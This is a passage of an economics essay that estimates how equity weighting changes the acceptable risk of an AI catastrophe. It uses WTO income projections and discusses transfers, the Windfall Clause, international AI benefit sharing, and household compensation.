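| Share of world income | 64.5% | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| v under log utility | 6.00 | 3.95 | 1.85 |
| Income gain, no catch-up in technology | 13.7% | 10.6% | 7.6% |
| Income gain, catch-up in using AI | 12.4% | 14.1% | 15.3% |

Take the scenario with no catch-up, which the WTO uses as its benchmark. Under log utility, a 13.7% rise in income is worth ln(1.137), or 0.128 years of consumption. The corresponding gains are 0.101 for middle-income countries and 0.073 for low-income ones. Averaged over people, the gain is 0.1030 and v is 4.113, so the weighted acceptable risk is

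0.1030 / (4.113 + 0.1030) = 2.44%

Averaged over dollars, the gain is 0.1184 and v is 5.261, so the unweighted acceptable risk is

0.1184 / (5.261 + 0.1184) = 2.20%

Equity weighting therefore raises the acceptable risk slightly, even though rich countries gain the most.

The next table repeats the calculation for other scenarios and assumptions. In the first row, high-income countries gain 13.7% and other countries gain nothing. In the last two columns, η = 1.5 sets both the equity weights and how quickly the value of extra income falls as income rises.

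| Who gains | Log utility: unweighted | Log utility: weighted | v = 6 everywhere, η = 1: unweighted | v = 6 everywhere, η = 1: weighted | v = 6 everywhere, η = 1.5: unweighted | v = 6 everywhere, η = 1.5: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries only | 1.55% | 0.54% | 1.36% | 0.37% | 1.32% | 0.12% |
| Everyone, no catch-up | 2.20% | 2.44% | 1.94% | 1.69% | 1.88% | 1.53% |
| Everyone, better infrastructure and policy | 2.15% | 2.73% | 1.89% | 1.89% | 1.84% | 1.81% |
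| Everyone, catch-up in using AI | 2.27% | 3.07% | 2.00% | 2.12% | 1.94% | 2.11% |

In the first and last rows, the direction of the effect is the same under every assumption. Equity weighting lowers the acceptable risk by about two-thirds or more if only rich countries gain, and raises it if poorer countries catch up in using AI. In the no-catch-up scenario, the direction depends on the value of life. Weighting raises the acceptable risk under log utility and lowers it when v is the same everywhere.

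In the no-catch-up scenario, raising η to 1.5 widens the gap between the weighted and unweighted figures, mainly because of the poorest countries. They have 9% of the world's people but a quarter of the total weight at that value, and their projected gain is the smallest.

### What could reverse the benchmark result

Middle-income countries largely determine whether equity weighting raises or lowers acceptable risk, since nearly three-quarters of the world's people live in them. In the no-catch-up scenario, their gain in wellbeing is 78% of that in high-income countries. Under log utility, 66% would be enough for their own risk limit to match that of high-income countries, but they would need 100% if v were the same everywhere.

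Equity weighting raises the acceptable risk if the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life is above about 1.12 and lowers it if the elasticity is below that. The published estimates and official defaults discussed earlier fall on both sides of this value, so the available evidence on the value of life cannot show whether equity weighting raises or lowers the acceptable risk in this scenario.

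The approximate incomes matter less. Under log utility, the average income of middle-income countries would have to reach about $13,900 before their own risk limit fell to that of rich countries. That is close to $13,935, the top of the World Bank's middle-income range for 2024.

Adjusting for prices would make a bigger difference, because a dollar buys more in poorer countries. If middle-income countries had a quarter of rich-country purchasing power per person and low-income countries had 3.5%, the log-utility figures would be 2.12% unweighted and 2.16% weighted, so equity weighting would hardly matter.

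Foreign ownership could reverse the log-utility result, because the WTO's GDP figures include profits that go to owners abroad. If owners in high-income countries received more than about 15% of the gain produced in poorer countries, equity weighting would lower the acceptable risk under log utility too. Ownership also becomes more important in the WTO's simulations because the return on capital rises by about 14 percentage points relative to wages.

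The levels in the table are illustrative, since an AI able to kill everyone would probably change incomes far more than the WTO projects. Multiplying every gain in the no-catch-up scenario by ten raises the log-utility figures to 13.4% unweighted and 15.1% weighted. With the same v everywhere, the figures are 11.9% and 10.9%. The acceptable risk rises about sixfold, but equity weighting still raises it in the first case and lowers it in the second.

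Leaving out baseline growth makes the levels too high, while leaving out longer lives makes them too low.

### How much sharing it takes

Governments and companies can change who gains from AI, and a transfer from rich to poor can change the effect of equity weighting even if the technology stays the same. In the two-region example, 15% of people are rich and the other 85% each consume a tenth as much as a rich person. Suppose AI raises rich incomes by 10% a year and does nothing for the poor, but the rich region gives part of its gain to the poor region.

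| Share of the gain transferred | Growth in the rich region | Growth in the poor region | Acceptable annual risk, unweighted | Acceptable annual risk, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 1.24% | 0.37% |
| 10% | 9% | 1.8% | 1.24% | 0.70% |
| 26% | 7.4% | 4.6% | 1.24% | 1.24% |
| 50% | 5% | 8.8% | 1.24% | 2.04% |
| 85% (equal dollars per person) | 1.5% | 15% | 1.24% | 3.21% |

The unweighted figure stays at 1.24% because a transfer moves dollars without adding any. The weighted figure rises with every dollar transferred, and it equals the unweighted figure when the rich region transfers about 26% of its gain.

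That matches the poor region's share of the dollar value of the lives at stake, as the sign rule requires. At that point, both regions would accept a risk of up to 1.24%. With larger transfers, the poor region would accept more risk than the rich one.

The value of life again affects the threshold. If v is 6 in both regions, the poor region's share of the loss and the break-even transfer are both 36%.

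Waste raises the required transfer too. If half of the money is lost in the transfer, the rich region has to give up 41% of its gain before the weighted and unweighted tests give the same acceptable risk. That risk is about 0.98%, because the waste has destroyed some of AI's benefit.

A promise to share the gains counts for less than an actual transfer, because society has to decide whether to take the risk before the gains exist, and the rich could change their minds afterwards. If they promise half of their gain but have only a 50% chance of keeping the promise, the expected transfer is 25% of the gain, just short of the break-even share.

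The transfer needed is much smaller in the WTO's no-catch-up scenario because poorer countries already gain something. With the same v everywhere, rich countries would have to transfer about 5.6% of their gain if everyone in poorer countries received the same number of dollars, or 9.5% if everyone received the same percentage increase in income. At 2024 incomes, that is roughly $550 billion to $930 billion a year, compared with about $210 billion in official development aid in 2024.

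### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) propose that AI companies commit in advance to donating part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. They are concerned that a few companies could collect such profits after "humanity at large will have borne the risk".

The proposed donation works like an income tax, with brackets set as shares of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above 10%. Tying the brackets to world output stops inflation and ordinary growth from triggering the donation.

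In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest, for a total of about $488 billion.

That enormous donation would be only 9.8% of the company's profit, compared with the 26% break-even transfer in the two-region example. A company that captured all of AI's gains as profit would have to earn about 13% of world output before the clause required it to give away 26% of that profit. The money would also have to go to poor countries, but the clause is meant to benefit humanity broadly and could, for instance, pay to retrain workers who lose their jobs in rich countries.

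The WTO's no-catch-up scenario requires a smaller transfer, about 0.5% to 0.8% of world income. The $488 billion donation is 0.18% of world output, so three to five companies giving that much could cover the transfer if all the money reached poorer countries.

An early promise is attractive mainly because it costs little to make. O'Keefe and colleagues assume that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year forever from 2060. Discounting at 10% a year, they estimate the expected cost today at about $650 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Their stated assumptions imply about $1.1 billion, but that is still small for a major technology company. They argue that American corporate law should allow the promise for the same reason it allows stock options, which can be cheap when a company grants them and worth billions later.

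Governments could tax the profits instead, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall. But a company can sign the clause without waiting for a political majority, and the money can cross borders, which most tax revenue does not. The second advantage matters more here than it would in a debate about inequality within one country, because the sign rule depends on how the gains are divided between countries.

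Enforcement is a harder problem. A company could move profits through its accounts, find a loophole or refuse to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting could prevent some but not all of this. The clause also applies only to profits. If competition keeps AI companies' profits low, the clause will transfer little, even if nearly all of the users who gain are in rich countries.

### Sharing access, resources or money

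Money is only one of the things that countries could share. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three approaches:

- sharing the resources needed to develop AI, such as computing power, data and skilled people
- sharing access to finished AI systems, for example through cheaper subscriptions or models that anyone can download
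- sharing the proceeds, through cash transfers, shares in AI companies or a global development fund

Financial transfers match the two-region calculation most closely because they raise poor people's incomes directly. The other approaches raise what poor countries produce, so their effect depends on whether people there can use AI. Only about one person in five in low-income countries has internet access, according to Bacchetta and colleagues. The WTO notes that some low-income countries have reserved the right to charge tariffs of up to 45% on AI-related goods. Someone who cannot get online can still use a cash transfer to buy food or a solar panel.

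Resources and access could still do more than cash in the long run. In the WTO's catch-up scenario, the gain of low-income countries doubles through their own use of AI, without an annual payment that a foreign government could cancel. Many governments also want some control over the technology their economies depend on, which cash does not provide. Dennis and colleagues call this control technological self-determination.

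The countries that lead in AI may have their own reasons to share. Sharing could win them allies, open markets for their companies or persuade other governments to adopt safety rules. For the same reasons, they could limit what they offer, as the United States already does with export controls on advanced chips, or use sharing to put pressure on weaker countries. Dennis and colleagues also consider the possibility that markets will spread AI so quickly that sharing programmes are unnecessary. In that case the projections of catch-up would be more accurate, and equity weighting would raise the acceptable risk without any transfer.

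### When wider access adds danger

In the cases considered so far, sharing changes who gains without changing the probability of catastrophe, but some kinds of sharing could change both. Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access could put dangerous capabilities into more hands and intensify the competition that leads developers to neglect safety. A model that helps a clinic in Malawi interpret test results might also help someone design a pathogen, and once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot take it back.

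The benefits of sharing must then at least offset the risk it adds, and the WTO scenarios give a rough limit on that risk. The table shows the largest one-time risk that wider access could add and still break even. It assumes that wider access moves the world from no catch-up to catch-up in using AI, and that the risk would otherwise be close to zero.

| Assumption about v | Additional risk, unweighted | Additional risk, weighted |
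|---|---|---|
| Log utility | 0.07% | 0.64% |
| v = 6 everywhere | 0.06% | 0.44% |

Equity weighting makes the additional risk that wider access could justify seven to nine times as large. The unweighted figures are low partly because high-income countries gain slightly less in the catch-up scenario, which cancels much of the benefit when gains are counted in unweighted dollars. People who care more about the poor should therefore be more willing to accept some danger from spreading AI, provided that spreading it produces catch-up. If it produces only more users and no extra income, health or other benefits, it justifies no additional risk.

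Even the weighted limits are small. An access programme that raised the chance of a global catastrophe by one percentage point would exceed the limit in both rows. Nobody can measure such a change reliably, so the calculation favours ways of sharing gains that avoid adding to the risk, such as cash transfers, which don't give anyone a more dangerous model. Dennis and colleagues likewise recommend starting with low-risk options, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI applications designed for development goals, while governments negotiate over anything more ambitious.

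Access can also be partial. A company can offer a model through its own servers, where it can monitor use and block some requests, instead of releasing it for anyone to download. Or it could share narrow tools for farming or medicine and withhold its most capable general system. These options keep much of the benefit, though they leave poorer countries dependent on the company that runs the service.

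Sharing might also make a catastrophe less likely. Countries that expect to benefit from AI developed elsewhere have less reason to race to build their own, and leading countries could make access conditional on safety standards. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that distributing profits internationally would reduce hostile competition. If sharing lowers the danger while raising poor countries' incomes, it passes both the weighted and the unweighted tests as long as it doesn't cost too much. Whether sharing raises or lowers the danger overall probably depends on what countries share and with whom, and there is little direct evidence.

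### Transfers and support for AI development

Sharing the gains can also affect whether people allow AI development. *Hedging the Singularity* models a typical household that could lose its income to AI and cannot insure against that loss because founders and early investors own much of the valuable AI business. The household can block AI development by giving up 1% of its consumption forever.

In the numerical example, the household starts with 70% of total consumption. A sudden advance in AI raises the total by half. The household then has a 70% chance of receiving everything, which would more than double its consumption, and a 30% chance of its share halving, which would cut its consumption by 25%. A very risk-averse household blocks AI, even though total output rises in both cases and the good outcome is more than twice as likely. If it could buy a stake in all AI businesses, it would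 allow development.

A government transfer can replace the missing insurance. In this example the household is nearly indifferent between its options, so a tax of about 1% on the AI owners' consumption in the bad outcome would change its choice. Leaving the household no worse off than before in that outcome would require a tax of about 20%.

Larger gains make compensation easier. The paper also considers an advance that multiplies total consumption by ten but cuts the household's share to a twentieth of its former level, so that its consumption halves. A tax of less than 4% would restore what the household lost. With a 30% tax, it would end up with 3.5 times its original consumption even if the government wasted 27% of the revenue.

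AI agents wrote almost all of the paper, and the economist who supervised them says in the preface that the general result about blocking AI is wrong unless extinction risk is excluded. The error arises because the model assigns extinction a wellbeing of zero but gives every living person a negative number, so dying counts as better than living. The model therefore cannot be used to determine how much catastrophe risk a transfer would justify. The numerical example still holds, since the household blocks AI even when the chance of extinction is zero.

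Applying the argument to countries needs more caution. In the model, the household can stop AI and its government can tax the winners, but most poor countries can do neither. They could refuse to host data centres, withhold minerals or oppose an international agreement, but they could not stop an American or Chinese company from training a dangerous model. Rich countries might therefore develop AI without offering them anything, even where sharing a modest part of the gains would make the risk acceptable to both.
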